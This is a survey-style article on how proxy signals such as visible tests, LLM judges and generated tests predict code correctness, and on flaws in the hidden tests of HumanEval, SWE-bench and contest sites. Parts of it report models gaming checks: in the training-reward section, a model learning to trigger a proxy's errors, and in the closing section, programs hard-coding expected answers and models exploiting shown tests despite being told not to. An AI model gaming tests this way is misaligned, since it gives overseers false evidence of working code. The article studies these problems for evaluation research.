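# Proxy measures of generated code correctness when hidden tests are unavailable

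## Correct code, hidden tests and what a proxy has to predict

Large language models write programs from descriptions in ordinary language, and people mostly check those programs by running them on some inputs and comparing the results with the ones they expected. Often the tests needed for this check are unavailable, either because nobody has written them yet or because the builders of a benchmark keep them secret so that nobody can fit a model to them. Developers, benchmark builders and model trainers then use a proxy, a measurable signal that stands in for the missing test result, such as a pass on whatever tests are available or another language model's assessment of the code.

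A proxy can be wrong even on a very small task. HumanEval is a set of 164 hand-written Python problems that Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. One of its problems asks for a function that returns the sorted unique elements two lists have in common. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, printed a solution that ChatGPT wrote. The program collects the shared elements in a list, sorts the list, and then in its last line turns the list into a set and back again. A Python set keeps no order, so the last line can undo the sorting. For the lists [5, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2] the function still returns [2, 3], which is right, and it passes all of HumanEval's tests for the problem. On an input outside that suite, [6, 8, 1] given twice, Liu and colleagues got [8, 1, 6] where the answer should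 be [1, 6, 8]. (The standard Python interpreter places small whole numbers in a set by their remainder after division by the size of an internal table, which starts at eight slots. So 2 and 3 come out in order by luck, and 8 lands in slot zero, ahead of 1.)

### Specifications, tests and oracles

The one-line description of the function is its specification, which states what the program should do. A test pairs an input with a check on the output, usually a comparison with an expected value. An oracle is anything that reliably determines whether an output is correct for a given input, so a test with a correct expected value is an oracle for that one input.

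Test inputs are easy to generate, but it is harder to determine the correct output for each one. Liu and colleagues raised the average number of tests per HumanEval problem from 9.6 to 764.1 by having ChatGPT propose inputs and a program mutate them. This worked only because each problem came with a reference solution, a program that people had accepted as correct, so they could run it and the candidate on the same input and compare the outputs. Without a reference, the correct outputs have to be worked out some other way, which software engineers call the oracle problem. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues describe it as the challenge of telling desired behaviour from incorrect behaviour for a given input, and say that nearly four decades of research on generating inputs had left it largely untouched. Partial solutions include treating a crash as a fault,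 which it usually is whatever the specification, and using an earlier version of a program as the reference for the next one. Where these don't suffice, the last resort is the judgement of a person who knows informally what the program is for.

Barr and colleagues also define an ideal oracle, the ground truth, which always gives the right answer, and they measure real oracles against it. Nobody has such an oracle except in trivial cases. A sound oracle accepts only correct behaviour and a complete one accepts all correct behaviour, but in general no oracle does both. Proxies for code correctness fail in the same two ways, by accepting incorrect code or rejecting correct code.

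The problem can also lie in the specification. Liu and colleagues found that benchmark task descriptions often omit which inputs are allowed or how the function should handle errors. Two programs that treat negative numbers differently may then both fit the description, but a test suite that covers negative numbers will fail one of them.

### What "correct" can mean

In the strictest sense, a program is correct if it does what the specification requires on every permitted input. No algorithm can decide this for programs in general, because Rice's theorem shows that every non-trivial property of the function a program computes is undecidable. People can still prove that a particular program meets a formal specification, but most generated code comes with at best an informal description in English.

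A weaker definition of correctness requires the right output only on a typical input. *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Valentin, Madadi and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this by assuming a probability distribution over inputs that represents expected use. It defines the pointwise error as the probability that a generated program and a correct one give different outputs on an input drawn from that distribution. Anyone with an oracle can estimate this error by sampling, but small samples often miss rare failures. A program that fails on one typical input in a hundred passes ten random tests about 90% of the time, and it takes 299 random tests to have a 95% chance of catching it. The error also depends on who decides which inputs are typical. ChatGPT's list function does well if most callers pass short lists of numbers below eight, and badly otherwise.

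Benchmarks record only whether a program passes one particular finite suite of tests. *CodeForge-MA* (2026), a paper on generating code in several programming languages, uses the standard definition, under which a program is functionally correct if it passes every test in the hidden suite. Anyone who has the suite can check this by running it. A program that is correct on every input will pass any suite that contains no mistakes (some hidden suites do contain them), but a program that passes may still be wrong on inputs the suite doesn't test. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) call their unit-test checker "error-free" but note that the term refers only to test outcomes, since a finite suite does not establish correctness on every input. Most published figures for how well a proxy predicts correctness actually measure how well it predicts whether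 a program passes one suite.

### Who can see which tests

Tests differ in who can read or run them, and this matters because a program's author, human or model, can write code to fit any test they have access to.

| Kind of test | Can the program's author see it? | Can whoever estimates correctness see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | Yes, while writing | Yes |
| Held-out | No | Yes |
| Hidden | No | Not when making the estimate |
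| Generated | Depends on how people use it | Yes |

Several HumanEval descriptions include visible tests in the form of worked examples, such as a list and the value the function should return for it. The hidden tests are the unit tests that determine the score and are left out of the prompt. Chen and colleagues count 7.7 of them per problem on average. A coding agent, a language model that edits files, runs commands and submits a finished change, can typically run the tests already in its project. A benchmark runs further tests after the agent has stopped.

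A generated test is one written by a language model. It is visible if the program's author can run it while working, and held-out if somebody else applies it afterwards. Generated tests differ from others in that their expected output may be wrong.

Researchers need the true verdicts to evaluate a proxy, so their experiments usually use held-out tests in place of hidden ones. They compute the proxy without these tests, then run the tests and count how often the results disagree with the proxy. Some proxies must work without any tests. *Inferring Code Correctness from Specification* (Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) studies the case where a user has one program and its description, but no tests, examples or feedback.

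### A proxy as a classifier

In the simplest case, a proxy accepts or rejects each program, and the hidden suite later does the same. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong programs that the proxy accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of correct programs that it rejects. Machine-learning papers usually call these the false positive rate and the false negative rate. A developer looking at an accepted program instead wants to know how likely it is to be correct, which is the precision, or the share of accepted programs that are correct.

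Youden's J combines a proxy's two error rates into one number, the acceptance rate for correct programs minus the acceptance rate for wrong ones. A perfect proxy has a J of 1, while a coin toss or a proxy that accepts everything has a J of 0. If J is negative, the proxy accepts a larger share of wrong programs than of correct ones.

A proxy that accepts 95% of correct programs and 40% of wrong ones has a J of 0.55. Its precision depends heavily on the base rate, the share of correct programs among those it is given.

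| Correct programs in 100 | Correct ones accepted | Wrong ones accepted | Precision | Accuracy | Accuracy of one fixed verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19 | 32 | 37% | 67% | 80% (reject all) |
| 60 | 57 | 16 | 78% | 81% | 60% (accept all) |
| 90 | 85.5 | 4 | 96% | 91.5% | 90% (accept all) |

Accuracy here is the share of all verdicts that are right. When 20 of 100 programs are correct, the proxy is less accurate than a rule that rejects everything. When 90 are correct, its accuracy is 91.5%, only 1.5 percentage points better than accepting everything. The base rate also changes how often a rejection is mistaken. At a base rate of 20%, only one in 49 rejected programs is correct. At 90%, the proxy rejects 4.5 correct programs for every 6 wrong ones, so over 40% of its rejections are mistakes.

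This is why accuracy figures from two benchmarks can't be compared directly. One paper could report 67% and another 91.5% for the same proxy with the same error rates, only because the second benchmark was easier for the model that wrote the programs. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) shows that precision has the same defect, as does the F1 score, a common blend of precision and the acceptance rate for correct items, but that J does not. It recommends reporting balanced accuracy, which is (J + 1)/2. For the proxy in the table, balanced accuracy is 77.5% in every row.

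However, J stays fixed across base rates only if wrong programs are about equally hard to spot in different benchmarks, and likewise for correct ones, which is often not the case. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a checker that works without a reference answer and rejected 68% of wrong responses from a weak generator but only 17% from a strong one. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) likewise found, on three code benchmarks, that false acceptance rises with the ability of the model that writes the programs. A useful report on a proxy therefore gives both error rates, the base rate, and the name of the model whose programs the proxy judged.

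### Scores, thresholds and picking the best

Many proxies give each program a score and accept it if the score reaches a threshold. Tambon and Papadakis run a program on several inputs, ask a language model whether each input and output fit the specification, and use the share of favourable answers as the score. Raising the threshold reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections. The ROC curve shows this trade-off by plotting the share of correct programs accepted against the share of wrong programs accepted at each threshold.

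AUC is the area under that curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct program scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half (*Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, 2026). A score with no information gives an AUC of 0.5. If there are no ties, an AUC of 0.8 means that the correct program scores higher in four out of five such pairs.

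Calibration measures how well a verifier's scores work as probabilities. If a verifier gives 0.9 to a large group of programs and 60% of them are correct, it is badly calibrated at that score, with a gap of 0.3. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) calculates the expected calibration error by sorting programs into ten bins by score and averaging the gaps between each bin's average score and its share of correct programs, with more weight on fuller bins. A verifier can do well on calibration and badly on AUC, or the reverse. Halving every score doesn't change the AUC, because the programs stay in the same order, but it makes a well-calibrated verifier badly calibrated. A verifier that gives every program the base rate as its score is perfectly calibrated but has an AUC of 0.5.

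The remaining measures are shares of tasks solved. Pass@1 is the share of tasks on which a single generated program passes the hidden suite. Pass@K is the share on which at least one of K programs does. To estimate it for one task, Chen and colleagues generate n programs, count the c that pass, and compute the chance that a random choice of K out of the n contains at least one of those c:

$$\text{pass@}K = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{K}}{\binom{n}{K}}$$

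They then average over tasks. With 3 passing programs out of 10, pass@1 is 30% and pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 92%.

Pass@K, as Chen and colleagues note, is the result of having an oracle with access to the tests pick the best of K programs. A user has no such oracle, so pass@K does not measure what they would experience. Best@K is the share of tasks solved when a proxy picks one of the K programs instead. It can never exceed pass@K on the same programs, and the gap between them is the share of tasks where at least one program was correct but the proxy picked an incorrect one. This gap was large in 2021. Codex-S, an early OpenAI code model, solved 37.7% of HumanEval problems with one program per problem. With 100 programs per problem, at least one passed for 77.5% of problems. Picking the program with the highest average log-probability per token under the model solved 44.5%, about a sixth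 of the way from 37.7% to 77.5%.

### Four uses, four demands

A developer who must merge or discard a single change has no other candidates to compare it with. The proxy must therefore have high precision at the base rate of correct code in that developer's own work and, if it gives scores, be well calibrated. Suppose that shipping a bug is nine times as bad as needlessly rechecking good code. Accepting the change is then the better choice only if the probability that it is correct is above 0.9, and a score can guide that decision only if nine in ten programs scored 0.9 are correct. A high AUC does not help much here because AUC measures how well the scores rank programs, not whether they match the actual probability of correctness.

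*Choosing among candidates.* Here calibration drops out, because any rescaling that keeps the order also keeps the winner. Precision remains, and it sets a ceiling. Iyengar works out the case in which a system generates N programs for a task and submits a random one from those the proxy accepts, or nothing if it accepts none. Let p be the chance that a single program is correct, and let the proxy accept correct programs at rate τ and wrong ones at rate f. The proxy accepts a given program with probability s = τp + f(1 − p), and a given program is both correct and accepted with probability a = τp. The chance of submitting a correct program is then

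$$S_N = \frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right)$$

The term in brackets is the probability that the proxy accepts at least one program, and it quickly approaches 1 as the number of programs grows. The success rate therefore has a ceiling of a/s, which is the proxy's precision. If the model gets a task right 20% of the time, ten programs include a correct one with probability 89%, but a system using the proxy in the table submits a correct one only 37% of the time, and would still do so with a thousand programs. If the system instead submits the program with the highest score, the ceiling is the precision at the very top of the score range, which may be higher or lower than the average.

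Selection therefore depends mostly on the top of the proxy's score range, which small trials hardly test. Dorner et al. (2026) proved in *ROC-N-Reroll* that the shape of the verifier's ROC curve determines the accuracy of best-of-N selection on a given problem, and that results with few candidates do not in general predict results with many. Their experiments used mathematics problems, but the proof does not depend on the subject. Pooled AUC can also mislead, because a proxy that gives high scores to all programs for easy tasks can earn a good AUC across tasks without being able to rank the candidates for any one of them. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repair tasks from real software projects, Iyengar measured an AUC of 0.79 for one verifier when pooling all tasks and 0.75 within tasks, and only the within-task figure is relevant to selection.

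Ranking models can be the use least affected by a proxy's errors. If a model's true pass rate is x, a proxy with fixed error rates accepts a share of its programs equal to x times the acceptance rate for correct programs, plus 1 − x times the acceptance rate for wrong ones. Collot and colleagues conclude that the proxy multiplies every difference between models by J. With the proxy in the table, models that truly solve 60% and 70% of tasks appear to solve 73% and 78.5%. The order is right, but both figures are too high, and the gap shrinks from 10 points to 5.5, so an evaluator needs nearly three times as many tasks to detect it. In 100,000 simulated comparisons by Collot and colleagues, the judge with the best balanced accuracy was the best at ranking models 75.2% of the time, against 61.7% for the judge with the best F1 score.

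Without using an oracle, Valentin and colleagues ranked 16 language models by how often each model's own programs disagreed with one another. This ranking correlated at 0.92 or more with the ranking by pass@1. However, the same measure missed about a third of the tasks on which a model made errors, which would be a serious weakness if it were used to judge a single program.

All this assumes that the proxy's error rates are the same for every model in the ranking. Suppose the proxy accepts 60% of one model's wrong programs, perhaps because they look tidier, but only 40% of every other model's. If that model solves 55% of tasks, it appears to solve just over 79% and ranks above the model that solves 70%.

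*Supplying a training reward.* In reinforcement learning, a model writes several programs for a task, the proxy scores them, and the training algorithm makes programs like the high-scoring ones more likely. The proxy therefore affects which programs it has to score later. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed this process for rewards with random errors and found that the outcome depends on the sign of J. When J is above zero, wrong programs die out and the errors only slow the learning, so even 40% false acceptance is tolerable. At zero the model drifts, and below zero wrong programs take over. Training runs on Python tasks with deliberately corrupted rewards also changed direction at J = 0.

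This holds only if the errors are random. If all the proxy's false acceptances in the table came from programs that catch every exception and return a default value, the rate would still be 40%, but the model could learn the trick, and the rate would climb as it did. Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that whether a model can learn to trigger an error matters more than how often the error occurs at the start. The pattern of errors matters even when no model could exploit them. Plesner and colleagues flipped 10% of test results while training an 8-billion-parameter model. When each flip applied to all the programs written for a task, the best validation score fell by about one point. When flips applied to programs or single test results separately, it fell by about four, though those settings had only two runs each.

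How well a verifier selects solutions is therefore a poor guide to how well it works as a training reward. Shum and colleagues compared two verifiers for coding agents that improved selection by almost the same amount, 4.7 and 4.5 points. Their AUCs differed by 0.095, and one had about three times the calibration error of the other. Training went smoothly with the better-calibrated verifier but became unstable and collapsed with the other.

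## How well hidden tests themselves measure correctness

Researchers score a proxy by comparing it with hidden tests, so any mistakes in the tests affect the proxy's measured error rates. Passing the hidden tests shows that a program is correct only if the specification settles what the program should do, the tests follow from the specification, the tests exercise the behaviour that matters, and the software that runs them records the results properly. Auditors have found failures of all four conditions, even in benchmarks that experts had checked by hand.

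Most of the evidence comes from SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task gives a coding agent an issue (a report of a bug or a missing feature) and the project's code from before the fix. The developers' own patch is the reference solution, and the hidden tests come from the pull request that contained this patch. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass after the fix, while others pass both before and after it and catch patches that break existing features. SWE-bench Lite is a subset of 300 tasks. In 2024, OpenAI selected the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified after three engineers had reviewed each of 1,699 tasks to screen out those with vague descriptions or unfair tests.

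### Incomplete specifications

People usually write issues for readers who already know the project, and they leave many details open. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) inspected 77 patches that had passed on SWE-bench Verified but behaved differently from the reference solution on some input. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, but could not settle the other 51 because the issue did not specify the detail on which the patch and the reference solution differed.

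One of the 51 concerns a crash in Matplotlib, a plotting library, that occurs when a user saves a figure with Python's pickle tool. The agent's patch discards the figure's link to its drawing canvas on saving and leaves the link empty after loading, while the developers' patch keeps the canvas accessible. Nothing in the issue indicates whether the canvas must be accessible after loading, so a hidden test that checked this would fail patches based on a reasonable reading of the issue.

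The 77 patches overrepresent unclear cases because Wang and colleagues drew them only from patches that differed from the reference. But unclear issues also occur outside this sample. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a review of 33 studies, cites an inspection of all 300 SWE-bench Lite tasks that found 10% of the issues lacked necessary information, such as a function name or an exact string that a solution had to contain.

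### Tests that demand more than the specification

An incomplete task description does the most harm when the hidden tests check a requirement it omits. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) covers 138 Verified tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or the description for 59.4% of the tasks.

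In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. One task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which does not appear in the issue, so a working solution that uses another name fails before any test of its behaviour runs. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked features that the description left out. A task from SymPy, an algebra library, describes one bug in a root-finding function, but the developers fixed three in the same pull request and the tests cover all three.

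OpenAI found flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks it audited, or 59.4%. It picked tasks that its model often failed, so this rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed tasks are 16% of the benchmark's 500, which is a minimum because the other 362 were not audited.

Such tasks also make a pass harder to interpret. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the description does not ask for. The model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from a later version of Django, the web framework. Passing this task therefore reflects the model's training data as much as its ability to work out a fix. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks in several programming languages.

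OpenAI withdrew that recommendation too later in 2026. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit in which an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as possibly broken. The flagged tasks then went through two reviews. In the first, coding agents ran the tests and studied the project's code, and a researcher made the final judgement. This review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). In the second, five engineers examined each task, and 249 were found to be broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark is broken, which may be too low because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter didn't flag.

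OpenAI sorts the flaws into four categories. Overly strict tests enforce details that the prompt does not give. Underspecified prompts omit requirements that the tests check and that nobody could reasonably infer. Misleading prompts contradict the tests or point towards the wrong behaviour. Low-coverage tests check too little of the requested feature, so incomplete solutions pass.

Low coverage is the only flaw that lets wrong programs pass, while the others mostly cause correct ones to fail. It was the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks according to the engineers, and in 4.1% according to the agent-led review. Excluding those tasks, both reviews found flaws that can fail correct programs in 23–25% of the benchmark. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse* reports a similar result from a separate audit of the full set, which judged 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable because of ambiguity or overly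 narrow tests.

In one of the broken tasks, the program has to convert table-of-contents entries into lines of Markdown. The prompt specifies the output down to individual spaces, and its examples have one space before the first vertical bar. The hidden tests require two, so a program can pass only if it departs from the prompt.

The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the top model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Low-coverage tests could explain many of these passes. The rest would require a lucky guess or, as with `edit_only`, knowledge of the original fix.

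### Behaviour the tests miss

Hidden tests can also accept wrong programs. This error became widely known through EvalPlus, Liu and colleagues' extension of HumanEval's tests, which exposed ChatGPT's unsorted list. Each EvalPlus problem has conditions that screen out invalid inputs, so a program can't fail for mishandling an input it never had to accept. *Probe to Generate* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that EvalPlus lowered pass rates by 15–20% on HumanEval and MBPP, another set of short Python problems.

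The method suits small functions with simple inputs. A patch to a large project may depend on a database or affect code several files away, which makes it hard to produce hundreds of valid inputs. Wang and colleagues instead compared each patch with the reference solution. They studied 877 patches that three agents had written and that had passed SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed in the original pull request, so Wang and colleagues first ran all the tests in each project. This step alone showed that 68 patches (7.8%) were wrong.

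Then they applied PatchDiff, their tool for finding differences in behaviour. It looks for functions that the existing tests call directly and that lead to the changed code. For each function, it prompts a language model with both patches to write a test that passes with one and fails with the other. It runs each test 20 times per patch to exclude those with erratic results. PatchDiff found differences in 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%), and 215 of these had passed every developer test.

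A patch that differs from the reference is not necessarily wrong, although Li and colleagues cite the 29.6% as the share of incorrect patches. Wang and colleagues combine the hand inspection with the developer tests to estimate that 11% of passing patches are wrong, which inflates an agent's score by about six percentage points. Their estimate counts none of the uncertain patches as wrong, and counting all of them would raise the share to about 31%. Most of the gap between 11% and 31% comes from vague issue descriptions, and more testing would not narrow it.

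Half of the 22 patches that they judged wrong fixed the issue but broke something else. In one SymPy task, users who created a point with automatic evaluation switched off got a false error about imaginary coordinates. The agent's patch skips the check for imaginary coordinates whenever evaluation is off, so SymPy then accepts ordinary points but also accepts points with imaginary coordinates, which it should reject.

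Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, used a language model to decide where a project needed more tests and to write them. When a patch that had passed the original tests got different results from the reference solution, two people with testing experience checked whether the original tests were to blame. *UTBoost* reports inadequate tests in 23 Lite tasks and 26 Verified tasks. Of the ag<br>ents' passing patches, 170 of 599 (28.4%) were wrong for those Lite tasks and 92 of 584 (15.7%) for those Verified tasks.

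These figures cover only tasks on which the new tests had already exposed a weakness, so they are not error rates for Lite or Verified. Boxi Yu, UTBoost's lead author, later worked on a study that applied UTBoost's tests to 11,041 passing patches from the whole of Verified and rejected 105, or just under 1%. That figure is no better as an estimate of how many patches are wrong. It is low partly because UTBoost missed most of the weaknesses that a more aggressive method then found.

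*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes that method. In the first of its two stages, a language model reads the issue, the reference solution and its tests, and writes more tests. It then loosens any that depend on incidental details of the reference, such as the wording of an error message. The system also identifies which nearby lines affect the changed code or depend on it, and requests tests for those that no test has run.

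A test can run a faulty line and still pass, so the second stage checks the tests themselves. The model writes altered versions of the reference solution, meant to contain subtle faults and still pass the original tests. Three language models vote on whether each version is relevant to the issue and whether it behaves differently from the reference. If a version they consider faulty passes the stage-one tests, the system writes a test to catch it, and if a version they consider equivalent fails, the system loosens the test responsible.

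The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents, and at least one patch failed on 251 of the 500 tasks. Scores fell by an average of 14.6 points. The leading agent's score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth. On 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, scores fell by an average of 16.5 points, so harder tasks do not necessarily come with better tests.

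Yu and colleagues call all the rejected patches incorrect, but a rejected patch isn't necessarily incorrect. They read the new tests for all 500 tasks, found 53 tasks where a test still required some peculiarity of the reference, and corrected these before reporting their main results. Excluding the 53 tasks lowers the rejections to 1,683, or 15.2%. They describe 53 out of 500 as a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but Wu and colleagues point out that this is the share of tasks with a bad added test, not the share of correct patches that the tests reject.

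One of Yu and colleagues' own examples is also debatable. In a Django task about how the framework hands a database password to another program, 25 patches pass the original tests but fail when the password is a number, because they don't convert it to text. This is a bug only if a password may be a number, and the issue doesn't mention that possibility, at least as Yu and colleagues summarize it.

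Li and colleagues also tested altered versions of the reference solution and found that at least one passes the original tests on 77% of Verified tasks. They kept a new test only if rewrites of the reference that behave identically pass it. With their tests, the scores of the top ten agents fell by 4.2% to 9.0%, well below the drop under SWE-ABS. Stricter screening may be only part of the reason, because the two studies used different sets of agents. The 7.8% from Wang and colleagues' first check is the most reliable of all these figures because it depends only on tests that the developers wrote. It is probably an underestimate for the three agents it covers.

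### Contest problems

Programming contests offer better conditions for testing because their problem statements are precise and set limits on the inputs, and experts write the tests. Even so, *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (Xie, Xie et al., 2026) found hundreds of wrong programs among those the contest site AtCoder had accepted. Xie and colleagues gave coding agents a problem statement and one accepted human solution, and asked for up to 50 inputs likely to break a wrong program. The agents could not see the official tests or the programs under audit. The researchers then ran the inputs on 20,375 accepted programs for 106 problems.

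The expected output for each input came from agreement among eight accepted solutions. A checking program, which a language model wrote from the problem statement alone, had to confirm that the input was legal. When a program failed, the right output was rechecked by a vote among a sample of 80 accepted solutions, and simple brute-force programs settled disputes.

The GPT-5.4 agent produced 729 repeatable failures. Xie and colleagues withdrew 125, nearly all from a single problem, because the larger vote favoured the failing program, and another 15 because the outputs differed only by rounding. This left 589 wrong programs, or 2.9% of the sample. Four other agents raised the total to 906, or 4.4%. People checked 203 of these findings by hand and overturned none.

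Both totals are minimum counts for the sample, the first 200 or so accepted programs for each problem, and do not give a rate for the whole site. The agents' tests are also no better overall than the official ones. Among programs with logic errors that AtCoder had rejected, the official tests caught 93.6% when Xie and colleagues reran them, compared with 91.9% to 93.2% for the five agents' tests. The GPT-5.4 agent's tests missed 1,136 programs that the official tests caught. Running both suites catches more errors than running either alone, because each misses some that the other catches.

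### Recording the result

Even a good test can mismeasure correctness if the benchmark misreads its result. SWE-bench extracts test results from a text log by matching patterns in each line. In one Django task, a test's log entry spanned two lines, and SWE-bench mistook a comment on the second line, "Regression for #9362", for the test's name. UTBoost corrected the log parser, which changed the lists of expected results for 271 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 164 of the 300 in SWE-bench Lite.

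Most of these log-reading errors did not change any verdict, but 79 patches on Verified and 64 on Lite had counted as passes when they should have failed. Yu and colleagues found 169 wrongly accepted patches on Verified, counting both misread logs and inadequate tests. Nearly half of them therefore came from misread logs, which additional tests would not have fixed.

Wu and colleagues describe an odder failure from early research on automatic program repair. The program under repair was the PHP interpreter, and the test setup used the patched interpreter to help judge its own test results.

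### Passing tests and passing review

Hidden tests check behaviour, but a developer maintaining the code also cares whether it is readable and documented. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has twice compared test results with human review. In METR's *Research Update*, an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two open-source projects and passed the developers' tests in 38% of its runs. METR staff reviewed 15 of its patches and considered none of them ready to merge into the project's main code.

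Four of the 15 patches had passed the tests. One of these four had a fault in its main function, and all four lacked adequate tests of their own. The reviewers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing patch usable. The tasks in the set had taken the developers 1.3 hours each. These figures are rough because there were only four passing patches and the reviewers came from outside the projects.

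In the larger study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR had four maintainers, who decide which changes go into a project, review 296 patches by five models on 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The maintainers weren't told who or what had written the patches, 265 of which had passed the hidden tests. They also reviewed 47 human patches that their projects had merged, and accepted 68% of them. METR divided the models' acceptance rates by this 68% to allow for inconsistency among reviewers. After this adjustment, about half of the passing patches would not have been merged, and the models' scores averaged 24 percentage points lower under review than under the tests.

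This gap does not measure how often the tests accept incorrect code, because maintainers rejected many patches for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, and only some for failing to resolve the issue or breaking other code. The maintainers' verdicts are also imperfect, since they rejected about a third of the human patches that their own projects had merged. Each agent had only one attempt, whereas human contributors can usually revise a patch after comments. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better.

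The maintainers also reviewed 31 patches, across 27 tasks, that had failed the hidden tests, and found only one task on which the tests had rejected valid work. This result isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's 59.4%. OpenAI picked tasks that its model often failed and checked whether their tests could reject a correct solution, while METR checked whether the tests had done so for particular patches. Finding one such task in 27 is also compatible with a true share of up to about 19%.

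### What agreement with hidden tests can prove

A proxy that agrees closely with hidden tests is good enough for estimating a benchmark score. Whether it can also recognize correct programs depends on how often the hidden tests are wrong and which programs they misjudge.

If a hidden test suite misjudges a share e of programs and a proxy agrees with the suite on a share a, the proxy's true accuracy lies between a − e, if it repeats all the suite's mistakes, and a + e, if it avoids them all. For example, suppose 70 of 100 patches pass the hidden tests. If 11% of the passing patches are wrong, as Wang and colleagues estimate, and no correct patch fails, the suite misjudges 8 patches. A proxy that agrees with the suite on 85 patches could then be right on anywhere from 77 to 93. When two proxies judge the same patches, one is certain to be more accurate only if its agreement with the suite is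 more than 16 percentage points higher.

A perfect proxy would agree with this suite on only 92 patches. It would reject the 8 wrong patches that the tests accept, so an experimenter who trusts the tests would record a false rejection rate of 11%. A proxy that copied every mistake in the suite would appear perfect. This could happen if a learned verifier trains on results from equally weak tests, or if a model misreads an issue in the same way when writing both the patch and the tests.

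A proxy is sometimes right when the official verdict is wrong, as with the agents' tests on AtCoder. Wu and colleagues describe another case, in which generated tests disputed 16 of 257 Java patches that earlier researchers had labelled correct, and a second look showed that ten of the labels were mistaken. An LLM judge is also right to approve a table of contents with the one leading space that the prompt requires, but SWE-bench Pro would count this as a false acceptance. Trusting official verdicts can even make a proxy worse. Xie and colleagues note that the builders of CodeContests-O, a set of contest problems with generated tests, treated the contest site's verdicts as the truth. If a generated test failed an accepted program, they changed the test, even though the program might have been wrong.

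However, a disagreement between a proxy and the hidden tests does not show which is wrong. The other six disputes over the Java patches were false alarms. On AtCoder, Xie and colleagues withdrew 125 failures after the larger vote and also discarded 1,094 accepted programs from the agents' findings because every input that broke them was illegal. Anyone who claims that a proxy measures correctness therefore has to check a sample of the disagreements against the specification, and leave cases undecided where the specification does not settle them. The sample should also include programs on which the proxy and the tests agree, because both can be wrong about the same program.

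## What passing the visible tests shows

If a program fails a visible test and the test is right, the program is wrong. A pass is harder to interpret, because many wrong programs pass too.

### The bound for random tests

The simplest case is one where the tests are independent random draws from the inputs that the program will meet in use. If the program fails on a share e of those inputs, it passes one test with probability 1 − e, and it passes n tests in a row with probability

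$$(1-e)^n$$

A program that fails on 5% of inputs has just under a 5% chance of passing 59 tests in a row, and a program that fails more often has an even smaller chance. So 59 straight passes support an error rate below 5% at 95% confidence. At the same confidence level, n straight passes support an error rate below about 3/n, and an error rate below one in a thousand requires 2,995 straight passes.

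The 95% means that a program with an error rate of 5% or more would pass all 59 tests at most one time in 20. It is not the probability that a program that passes is good. The difference matters when someone tests many programs and keeps the ones that pass. If a thousand programs each fail on 5% of inputs, about 49 will pass 59 tests, and every program kept will be faulty. The tester would need 194 tests to have less than a 5% chance of keeping any of the thousand.

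### Why visible tests are not a random sample

Visible tests are usually few. Contest problems come with about two example tests each, and even if these were drawn at random, passing both would only support an error rate below 78%.

People also choose the examples to explain the task, so they tend to pick short, ordinary cases. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), which describes a contest-programming system from DeepMind, includes a problem called Backspace. A program must decide whether someone typing a string s could end up with a string t by pressing Backspace instead of some of the letters. The example test contains four pairs of strings. A program that only checks whether s ends with t gets all four right, but it would wrongly reject "abc" and "a", even though pressing Backspace instead of the last letter of "abc" leaves "a". The hidden tests are longer and harder.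 One of them includes the pair "wlclsnht" and "ct", for which this program outputs no when the correct answer is yes.

The bound also assumes that the tests had no influence on the program. A program that stores the expected answers in a table passes every visible test, however many there are, and may fail on every other input. Models make some use of tests even when told not to. In *Artificial or Just Artful?* (2025), showing models the tests produced between 213 and 230 new passes per model, and between 211 and 227 when the models were also told not to use them.

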